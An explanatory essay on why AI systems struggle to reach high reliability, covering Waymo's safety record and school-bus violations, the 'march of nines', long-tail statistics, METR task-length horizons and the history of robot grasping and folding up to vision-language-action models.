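Crash rates measure the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff who assist them, so the staff could deserve some of the credit for the reduction in crashes. Waymo says an outside auditor found its cars to be autonomous by industry standards. Remote help probably explains little of the reduction, because a remote worker needs seconds to answer a question and a driver usually has less time than that to avoid a collision.

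Deaths are too rare to show yet whether driverless cars are in fewer fatal crashes than people. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. An average driver would have been in about one over the 50 million miles of that study, so Waymo's total of zero means little. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to report them separately. In the meantime, it points to its own simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The results are encouraging, though not independent. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

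### Average drivers and good ones

The human benchmark includes bad drivers as well as careful ones, so it measures how people drive on average rather than how well a person could drive, as Teoh and colleagues say. The typical driver is probably safer than this average, because a minority of dangerous drivers have a disproportionate share of crashes.

The insurance study's second benchmark, cars from model years 2018 to 2021, is slightly closer to a comparison with good drivers. These cars have better safety equipment, such as automatic braking, and fewer claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these cars. Its lead over all cars was almost the same. But people in newer cars also drive drunk or distracted, so this benchmark mostly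 compares Waymo with better cars.

Waymo compares how its software and a simulated human driver would each respond to a developing collision. The simulated driver is unimpaired and always has its eyes on the danger. Waymo has not turned this model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Police records show how many drivers in crashes were drunk, but there is no matching count of the miles that drunk and sober people drive.

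The evidence on people who drive for a living is also weak. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, compared human Uber drivers in San Francisco with automated cars. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human drivers. The comparison is much weaker for cars with nobody at the wheel, because Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles by then and companies had to report much more minor collisions than people do. Waymo says there are still no public data for a proper comparison with taxi drivers.

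To match Waymo, a group of human drivers would need about a third of the average rate of police-reportable crashes and about a fifth of the average rate of injury crashes. Careful, sober drivers on familiar roads might manage the first. The second looks harder, though Waymo's injury crash rate is lower partly because its cars sometimes drive empty, with no occupants to hurt.

Another approach is to count only crashes that better driving might have prevented. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. That is about one such crash every five million miles, several times the distance most people drive in a lifetime. The best human drivers may do as well, but nobody could tell from their records. On Waymo's benchmark, even an average driver goes about 265,000 miles between injury crashes, or some 20 years at 13,000 miles a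 year, so many mediocre drivers also have clean records.

Waymo's cars are clearly better than the average driver at avoiding crashes, and I expect they are also better than most sober drivers in the areas where they operate.

 There is no measurement that would place them at the top of the human skill range.

### Failures that crash rates miss

Crash statistics miss bad driving that doesn't lead to a crash. In 2022 and 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained of dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. The statistics include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but not cases in which a stopped Waymo delays a fire engine.

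Waymo has had trouble with regulators over school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly. The Austin school district then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in a letter on file with NHTSA. Five happened after Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

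Waymo updated its software again on 17 November and filed a formal software recall in December, which means fixing the code. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do and refused the district's request to suspend service.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes a violation in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, so the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the same bus. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle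 illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that investigators added another Austin case, from 25 March, to their inquiry. They are also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the November 2025 update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and its recall filing listed no collisions.

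None of these passes would show up in a crash rate. They matter because a learner driver knows the rule, and because every Waymo car runs much the same software. A fault in that software can recur across the fleet until engineers find it, whereas a person who misjudges a school bus affects only their own driving.

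## Why are the last rare failures the hardest to remove?

The rarer a failure is, the longer developers wait to see it and the longer they have to test to show that they have fixed it. An afternoon of testing is enough to expose the faults of a system that fails one time in ten, but a system that fails once in a million attempts may run for months without a problem and still be too unreliable for the job.

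Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called it a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine. The second nine is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and each removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. Karpathy claims that every nine takes about the same amount of work. Tesla got through two or three in his five years there, with more still to go.

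If each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy claims, a good demonstration shows very little about how close a product is to being ready. A product that needs six nines (99.9999%) still has five sixths of the work ahead when its demonstration has one (90%). Karpathy had a faultless ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought driverless cars were nearly ready.

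The number of nines depends on which failures you count. For its Arizona tests, which ended in 2018, Uber set a target of one intervention every 13 miles. That is 92% of miles without help, or about one nine. Average human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates drive 99.9996% of miles without an injury crash, which is between five and six nines. For deaths, the figure for Americans in general is nearly eight nines. Most interventions did not prevent a crash, so the true gap was smaller than these figures suggest, but it was still several nines.

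Karpathy's rule that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is his impression of one project, and he was not even sure how many nines Tesla had gained. The rule is also fairly optimistic, because it means that steady work makes failures fall exponentially.

### Chains of steps

Many tasks are a long series of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

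| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When a system's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it goes from failing most 100-step tasks to completing nine in ten. Each extra nine also lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. It has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%.

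METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that language model agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

### The long tail

A system needs many nines of reliability when its tasks chain many steps together. Those nines are hard to reach partly because of the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common.

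Suppose a car can meet infinitely many kinds of situation, and the frequency of the r-th most common kind is proportional to 1/rᵃ, where a is some number above 1. With a = 1.5, the tenth most common kind is about 32 times rarer than the most common, and the thousandth is about 32,000 times rarer.

After n observations, the car has probably met every kind whose frequency is well above 1 in n. That covers roughly the first n^(1/a) kinds on the list. The combined frequency of everything beyond rank R shrinks as R^−(a−1), so substituting n^(1/a) for R gives the share of driving that still consists of unseen situations:

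unseen share ∝ n^−(1 − 1/a)

With a = 1.5 the exponent is one third, so cutting the unseen share tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. About 10% of what the car encounters is new after a thousand observations, 1% after a million and 0.1% after a billion. These figures depend heavily on a, which is hard to measure for something like driving. A tenfold cut takes a hundred times as much data if a is 2, and a million times as much if a is 1.2.

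This looks much worse than Karpathy's rule. If every observation took the same effort, each nine would take a thousand times as much effort as the one before. The two are compatible if data collection grows exponentially. Ten doublings multiply any amount of data about a thousandfold, so a company that doubles its data at regular intervals would gain each nine in the same time. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, a 2017 report from the American research institute RAND, uses a similar argument for early release, because cars in widespread use would cover more miles and learn much faster.

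Engineers can also simulate rare events instead of waiting for them. Once they know that another car can throw a pedestrian into a self-driving car's path, as happened to Cruise, they can test thousands of variations. But someone has to encounter or think of the situation first, and the car may still mishandle a situation it has seen before.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

After engineers remove a rare failure, they still have to show that it is gone. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers.

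Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through the mile without one. The chance of n miles in a row without a death is Rⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, the cars must drive so far that a fleet with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding a death. That gives Rⁿ = 0.05, or

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

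Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For that rate, the formula gives about 275 million miles that the cars must drive without a death. A shortcut is to triple the average distance between deaths, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than people, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. If the cars are only 5% safer, it would have to drive 215 billion miles. The human death rate has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, so a car that is as safe as human drivers now may be less safe than they are in the future.

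The rates of less serious events are far easier to test. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for the crash rate. That is why good evidence about Waymo's injury crashes arrived years before any good evidence about deaths.

The assumption of a hundred cars now looks dated. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, the distance Kalra and Paddock say is needed to estimate a human-level death rate to within 20%. Waymo alone had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. But a fleet of 100,000 cars would already be in public use, so its miles could not serve as a test before release,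 which was the problem Kalra and Paddock raised.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies used a normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for RAND's results because the 275 million miles come from the exact formula above, and the larger figures assume dozens of deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonably accurate.

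A bigger problem is that developers keep changing the software. Strictly speaking, miles driven by last year's version are evidence only about that version. Companies partly get around this with simulation and tests of particular scenarios. Kalra and Paddock recommended both, but expected some uncertainty to remain whatever anyone did.

### A lost game, a dropped shirt and a fatal crash

How many nines a system needs depends on what a failure costs and whether it can try again.

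The self-taught version of AlphaGo beat its predecessor in 89 of 100 games. That is a crushing victory in Go, although as a measure of reliability it falls just short of "one nine", or 90 percent. Losing a game does no harm, and the program can start another immediately.

A robot that drops a shirt loses a few seconds. If it folds correctly 90% of the time and notices when it has failed, it can pick the shirt up and try again. If the attempts are independent, it succeeds within two tries 99% of the time and within three tries 99.9% of the time. Retrying makes the robot more reliable with no improvement in skill, though its owner may still find it too slow.

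A self-driving car can't retry after a fatal crash. Suppose that removing the driver saves $10 a ride and a fatal crash costs $10 million. The savings then cover the cost of crashes as long as there is less than one fatal crash per million rides. Society demands a lower rate than that. At five miles a ride, one death per million rides would be about 18 times the average American death rate per mile.

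AI also learns faster when its failures do little harm. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about how fast AI will change the economy, contrasts this with Waymo, which had to check each stage of its development in painstaking field trials.

Karpathy thinks production code needs many nines of reliability and a hobbyist's weekend project does not, because a mistake in production code can open a security hole and leak the personal data of millions of people. Patel notes that AI writes code so quickly that even if it made no more serious mistakes per line than a person does, it would still make them much more often.

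### How task length falls when AI has to be more reliable

METR's data on software tasks show how much shorter tasks must be for AI models to complete them more reliably. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI model six times on each task and fit a curve of its success rate against the time the experts took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

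GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report posted on LessWrong (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Requiring success four times in five instead of half the time therefore cut the length of feasible tasks by a factor of about 5.5.

That is a steeper fall than the chain formula predicts. If GPT-5 were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. The fall is probably steeper because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some short tasks are hard for the model, which lowers its success rate even when the chain has few steps.

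METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, mostly very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives about half a minute, but this is a rough guess because the curve wasn't meant to be accurate so far from its middle. The 80% horizon can also be misleading. METR (2026) warns that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

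Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. An 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within the range where difficulty is nearly constant, so a small change in ability could move it a long way.

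Newer models do much better, but METR's tests can no longer measure them precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the ratio between GPT-5's 80% and 50% horizons still held, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be a little over two hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also wrote that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

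METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability. If so, extra reliability will mostly come with time. On GPT-5's curve, each extra nine on tasks of a fixed length requires the 50% horizon to double about four more times. Cotra estimates that the horizon doubled a little under twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so at that pace a nine would take just over two years. This is close to Karpathy's experience at Tesla, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shape of METR's curve guarantees that every nine requires about the same number of doublings.

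The fall may be much larger in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not tested the models directly. But METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

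### Are the rare failures really this hard?

Failures are often not independent, which makes the chain formula less accurate. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a robot gets 99% of its steps right on average, but all its mistakes come from one home in ten, where it gets 90% right. It will complete a 100-step task in about 90% of homes, compared with 37% if the mistakes were spread evenly.

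Clustered failures are better for the average customer because they fall mostly on an unlucky few. They also make retries less useful, because a robot that cannot fold a shirt will probably fail on the same shirt again. In a fleet of cars, a shared fault can repeat in every vehicle, as Waymo's trouble with school buses showed. In imitation learning, one mistake makes the next more likely, so performance is worse than the formula predicts.

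A system can also avoid disaster by detecting trouble and stopping. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) developed monitors that run alongside a robot's control software. One checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, since a robot whose plans keep changing is probably about to fail. Another uses a model that processes images and language to judge whether the task is still on track. Neither needs examples of past failures, which is useful when failures are rare.

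A monitor that catches nine in ten failures in time to prevent harm makes harmful failures ten times rarer. But it can also raise many false alarms. If one step in 10,000 is a real failure and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Stopping after an alarm also has to be safe. It usually is for a robot holding a shirt, but a car that stops in the wrong place can block a fire engine, and a Cruise car did serious harm by pulling over.

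Stopping usually means a person has to help, too. Karpathy suspects that driverless taxis still depend on people, who now work where passengers can't see them, though he says he knows nothing specific about Waymo's system.

Patel's own objection about the long tail is that much of the time spent on self-driving went into giving cars reliable perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down a different road. Large general models already have much of this. Using them in a new field might therefore be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

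In the long-tail model, general knowledge merges many rare situations into a few familiar ones. A car that has to learn separately about sofas, ladders and mattresses on the road has many more situations to learn than one that understands large obstacles. If this raised a from 1.5 to 2, a tenfold improvement would require 100 times as much data instead of 1,000 times as much.

Karpathy only partly agreed. He said that general models have more flexible intelligence than a driving system but still make plenty of mistakes, and that nobody knows exactly how much they can do without extra work. He accepted that software is far easier to change and spread than anything physical.

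Patel's case has become stronger since then. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, playing games whose rules it had to work out for itself, so unfamiliar situations are clearly less of an obstacle than they were in 2025. But a player in a puzzle game has time to think and can recover from a wrong move, whereas a car in traffic has to respond within a fraction of a second, using a model small enough to run on board.

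## Why did robot hands lag for so long?

Robots have handled objects in factories since the 1960s, and they have long been faster and more precise than people when the parts are identical and in fixed positions. Robots fell behind people when the object, its position or its shape was unfamiliar. In 2015 the best robot in an Amazon contest took items off a shelf at less than a tenth of a warehouse worker's speed, and a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, needed a minute and a half to fold a towel.

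Factories avoided the problem by keeping unfamiliar things away from the robot. A clamp or tray holds each part in the same place, an engineer programs the movement once, and the robot repeats it all day. According to the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011), commercial robots could fit car parts together flawlessly but could not deal with anything new.

The hands stayed simple too. Engineers developed grippers with two parallel fingers in the mid-1960s, and these grippers are still the dominant kind, according to Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Suction cups are the other common choice, especially for boxes and parcels.

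### Why handling objects is hard

A camera can show a robot where a bottle is, but not how slippery it is. If a gripper holds the bottle between two fingers, friction has to carry the whole weight:

2μN ≥ W

Here N is the force with which each finger presses, W is the weight, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. A half-kilogram bottle weighs about 4.9 newtons. If μ is 0.6, each finger has to press with at least 4.1 newtons. If the bottle is wet and μ drops to 0.3, the minimum rises to 8.2 newtons. A robot that squeezed everything hard to be safe would crush a packet of biscuits.

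Forces also change abruptly when things touch. If an arm is so stiff that every millimetre of error adds 10 newtons, a finger that aims three millimetres below the surface of a table presses on it with 30 newtons, about the weight of a three-kilogram object. The same error does no harm in empty air. Each fingertip can also stick to an object, slide along it or lose contact, so five fingertips have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and the object may move differently in each.

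A human-like hand has about twenty joints to control. With only ten positions per joint, it would have 10²⁰ possible postures, far too many to check one by one.

Soft objects are harder still because they have no fixed shape. Six numbers describe where a mug is and which way it is turned. A program that tracks even a coarse grid of 100 points on a towel needs 300 numbers, and the folds hide most of those points from the camera.

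Finally, objects come in endless kinds, and even a single product can vary. The teams in Amazon's contest knew all 25 products in advance. But Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* that the rubber duck only sometimes came in a plastic bag, and that the bag greatly affected the robots' vision.

People cope with all this without noticing, which is why manipulation is a standard example of Moravec's paradox.

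### Folding a towel

In 2010, a Berkeley team led by Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and Pieter Abbeel got a two-armed robot to fold towels it had not encountered before. Standard factory methods could fold a towel once it was in a known position, but the hard part was getting it into that position from a heap.

The robot first had to estimate the towel's shape, which it did by picking the towel up and turning it slowly in front of two cameras. It then had to choose where to grasp, so it looked for two neighbouring corners, using their geometry and ignoring colour and pattern, which vary too much between towels. Next it planned arm movements to reach the corners and folded the towel on a table, smoothing it after each fold. *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (2010), a statement from Berkeley, reports that the robot succeeded in all 50 trials.

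The towel-folding robot was also slow, taking 20 minutes per towel at first and a minute and a half after years more work, according to NPR's *Robots Are Really Bad At Folding Towels* (2015). It could still fail on a bundled-up sock.

The method had more trouble with clothes. In *Bringing Clothing into Desired Configurations with Limited Perception*, Cusumano-Towner, Singh and colleagues (2011) had a robot hold up a garment with one gripper, grasp its lowest point with the other, let go with the first, and repeat. After two or three rounds, the robot was nearly always holding one of a few predictable points, such as the end of a trouser leg. It measured the garment's height and outline and compared them with simulated clothes to work out which garment it had and where it was holding it. Then it planned a series of grasps to reach a useful position, such as holding a shirt by the shoulders.

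The robot managed this in 20 of 30 trials, without having to fold anything. Only one of the ten failures came from perception, which was supposed to be the hard part. In the other nine, the robot could not reach a grasp point its program had chosen, because the program checked whether the cloth there was free to grasp but not whether the arm could get to it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues thought a better motion planner would fix this.

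The older pipeline relied on many such assumptions. The researchers had to measure each garment by hand, put a green background behind it and cover the table with foam so the grippers could slide under the cloth. The software also assumed that each gripper held a single point, so it could not interpret the image when a gripper caught both a sleeve and the waist of a T-shirt. As in driverless cars, an error in one step spoiled later steps.

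Correction is especially difficult with cloth because a slightly wrong movement can crumple the whole garment. The most natural solution is for the robot to look again after every movement, and by 2022 that worked fairly well. For *SpeedFolding*, Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 4,300 actions, some chosen by people and others tried by the robot on its own. The network used an overhead picture to select whether to fling the garment out flat, drag it or move one part of it. The robot then took another picture and repeated the process until the network classified the garment as smooth enough to fold.

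This robot successfully folded crumpled garments in 93% of attempts, taking under two minutes on average. It could fold 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems. It still needed a clear, flat table, and a person had to specify where the folds should go.

### Picking things off shelves and out of bins

Amazon ran contests from 2015 to 2017 to encourage researchers to build robots that could pick products in its warehouses. In the first, each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items off a shelf. About half of the 26 teams scored zero. The winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. Correll and colleagues estimated that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate. A person doing a harder version of the job picks about 400 an hour with very few errors.

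Many failures had little to do with grasping. One team's robot wound its vacuum hose around its arm because its planner did not account for the hose. Another team taped an umbrella to its robot to keep the hall's lights out of its cameras. Teams rarely encounter such problems in their own laboratories.

Suction did well because it needs only one accessible surface, while two fingers need a pair of opposing ones. Eight of the 13 teams that scored points used suction, although only nine of the 25 teams surveyed had it. The Berlin robot also did without motion planning, the usual method of computing a collision-free path before moving. Instead, it adjusted its movements using its camera and its pressure and force sensors. But the shelves were much emptier than those in a real warehouse, so suction and simple movements worked better than they would there.

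The bins were more cluttered in 2016, but the top ten teams' average picking score still rose by 38%. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the winner picked nine of 12 items. An Australian team won the last contest, in 2017, with Cartman, a low-cost robot that slid along straight rails instead of swinging a jointed arm.

Meanwhile, two research projects taught robots to pick up objects they had not been trained on. Dex-Net, from Ken Goldberg's laboratory at Berkeley, used synthetic data. For *Dex-Net 2.0*, Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) took 1,500 computer models of objects and calculated how well possible grasps would hold, allowing for errors in position and unknown friction. They paired these grasps with simulated images that recorded the distance to each point on the object, then trained a neural network on 6.7 million such examples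 to predict which grasps would work.

They compared Dex-Net with an older method, which recognises an object, matches it to a stored model and looks up a grasp. On eight awkwardly shaped objects that both systems knew, the older method succeeded 95% of the time and Dex-Net 93%. On ten new household objects, the older method fell to 52% and Dex-Net only to 80%. Each system made just 50 attempts at the new objects, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. It shows how much the older method relied on knowing the object beforehand. A slower version of Dex-Net succeeded in 94% of 100 attempts on another 40 household objects. In all these tests, each object lay alone on a table.

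Google used real robots instead. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven robot arms made 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins over four months, or about 800 robot hours. The system learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing. It used a single camera over the robot's shoulder and had no sense of touch. After 28,000 further attempts, it picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. It had learned to try again when an object slipped, and once knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grasp.

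The 96% success rate overstates the robots' skill, because they dropped each object back into the bin and could choose easy ones again. When a robot had to empty a bin of 28 objects within 30 attempts, its success rate was 88% over the first 20 attempts and 76% over all 30. It emptied the bin in two of five trials, and the objects left over were usually small ones stuck in a corner.

Speed improved more steadily, though the figures below are for different objects and conditions. MIT Technology Review reported the contest after 2015 and the first Dex-Net figure, and the last figure comes from Berkeley Automation's *Dex-Net*.

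| Picker | Items per hour |
|---|---|
| Best robot in Amazon's 2015 contest | about 30 |
| Best robots in a later Amazon contest | 70–95 |
| Dex-Net, around 2018 | 200–300 |
| Dex-Net 4.0, 2019, with a suction cup and a two-fingered gripper | more than 300 |
| People | 400–600 |

Around 2018, Dex-Net 4.0 was getting close to people at one of the simplest things a hand does, picking an object up and dropping it somewhere else. It was over 95% reliable on bins of up to 25 unfamiliar objects, and Goldberg expected robots to match or beat people's speed within five years.

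### A Rubik's cube in one hand

OpenAI attempted a task that required much more dexterity. Its robot hand had learned to turn a block in its fingers in 2018, and *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) described the next step, a Rubik's cube. Existing software worked out the solution, so the experiment tested whether the hand could carry it out. The hand learned entirely in a simulator, where the researchers kept varying the physics so that its skills would also work on a real cube.

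They tested the best version ten times. In 60% of the trials, it got far enough to solve a cube that needs 15 quarter-turns, but it solved the hardest kind of scramble, which needs 26, in only 20%. Those trials used a special cube with sensors that reported how far each face had turned. When the hand relied on cameras for that information, the rates fell to 20% and zero. In both setups, the hand worked inside a cage with a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips.

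To solve the hardest scramble, the hand had to complete 43 movements in a row, 26 to turn the cube's faces and 17 to flip the cube. By the chain formula, a 20% chance of completing all 43 means about 96% reliability per movement. That is between one and two nines, impressive for such a difficult task but too low for most jobs.

The hardware caused problems as well. The researchers had to rework the hand's cables and its artificial tendons, which wore out. A person would adjust to a slight change in their hand within minutes, but the program from the 2018 block experiment did much worse on the updated equipment. The average number of successful turns before the hand dropped the block or got stuck fell from 18.8 to 4.0 with the same program.

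### Was the software or the hand to blame?

The usual argument that software was the bottleneck is that the same motors and grippers do far more when a person teleoperates them. Around 2008, a person remotely controlled a Stanford robot called PR1 to tidy a living room, years before any robot could do that by itself. Surgeons have used da Vinci robots since around 2000 to stitch tissue with small jaws, and for most of that time the robots gave them almost no sense of touch.

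QT-Opt provides a cleaner comparison because only the software changed. It failed to pick up unfamiliar objects 4% of the time, while an earlier Google learning system failed 22% of the time on the same robots.

Teleoperation doesn't always help, though. In *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm* (2022), a study using robots that researchers could control over the internet, a person folding a garment remotely did not do significantly better than the algorithms. The study concluded that better basic movements would help more than better algorithms. This is only weak evidence against the software argument, because the person had an awkward interface and a single arm that could only pick up cloth and put it down. But it does show that whether human control helps depends on the task. A robot that can tidy a room under human control has good enough hardware for that task, but perhaps not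 for threading a needle.

Brooks thinks robot hands are inadequate because they lack touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. They detect pressure, vibration and the tiny slips before an object falls. In an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, she dropped matches, fumbled and took about four times as long.

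Brooks also argues that more data of the wrong kind will not solve this. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to record them in a form that preserved what people need. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch. Some companies train humanoid robots on videos of people's hands, which show movements but not forces. Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

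One reply to Brooks is that the woman with numb fingertips did light the match. She still had feeling in the rest of her hand, but the experiment suggests that losing fingertip touch makes a person slow and clumsy, not helpless, and she might have improved with practice. QT-Opt and OpenAI's hand also accomplished a lot without touch. Brooks can answer that QT-Opt only picked things up, and that OpenAI's hand needed a cage full of sensors to succeed three times in five on an easier version of one task.

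Brooks accepts that some tasks need little touch. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold towels by pinching, pulling and letting go. This takes a precision of only one to three centimetres, and the robot can check its grip visually. Holson's harder tests include hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

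Goldberg, who worked on both Dex-Net and SpeedFolding, thinks simple grippers can do a lot with good engineering. When Correll and colleagues surveyed teams from Amazon's first contest, 60% said that human-like hands were not on the critical path to using robots widely, and 20% disagreed. A suction cup has no fingers to coordinate and little that can break. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

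But each simple gripper struggles with some objects. Jeff Mahler, Dex-Net's lead author, says in CITRIS's *New Ambidextrous Robot May Redefine The Warehouse* that suction cups can't seal against porous things such as clothing, and that two-fingered grippers can't always reach both sides of a tool or toy. Giving the robot both grippers solves much of this problem for picking, but it doesn't help with doing up a button, where the robot has to move the object within its grasp.

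For picking and folding, the evidence mostly supports the software argument. Between 2010 and 2022, robots became about ten times faster at folding laundry while still using two-fingered grippers. For finer work the question is open, because nobody has built a hand with anything like human touch, so nobody knows what good software could do with one. Ordinary teleoperation can't answer it, since the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology device that Brooks describes comes closer to a fair test. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, moves the robot's fingers directly and feels the forces on their joints, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record what it touches.

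## Are robot foundation models ending the lag in manipulation?

Robot foundation models have brought robots close to human success rates on some repeated tasks, though the robots usually work more slowly than people. In unfamiliar homes they fail at roughly 20% to 40% of tasks, and they are far less skilled than a craftsperson. Most of the best results come from robots with two-fingered grippers, which supports the view that software was holding robots back on simpler jobs.

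### From a picture to a movement

Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes in camera images and an instruction in plain language, and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, so it can recognise objects such as toasters before it has controlled a robot. They add a smaller network, called the action expert, to produce the movements. Then they train the system on recordings of robots doing tasks, mostly under teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely.

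*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence. It has about five billion adjustable numbers and takes images from up to four cameras. If the instruction is broad, such as cleaning a kitchen, a separate network names the next small step, such as opening the fridge door. Another network can generate an image of how the scene should look after that step. The action expert, which contains 860 million of the VLA's adjustable numbers, then outputs 50 commands at once, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new plan based on fresh images, so it can correct itself two or three times a second.

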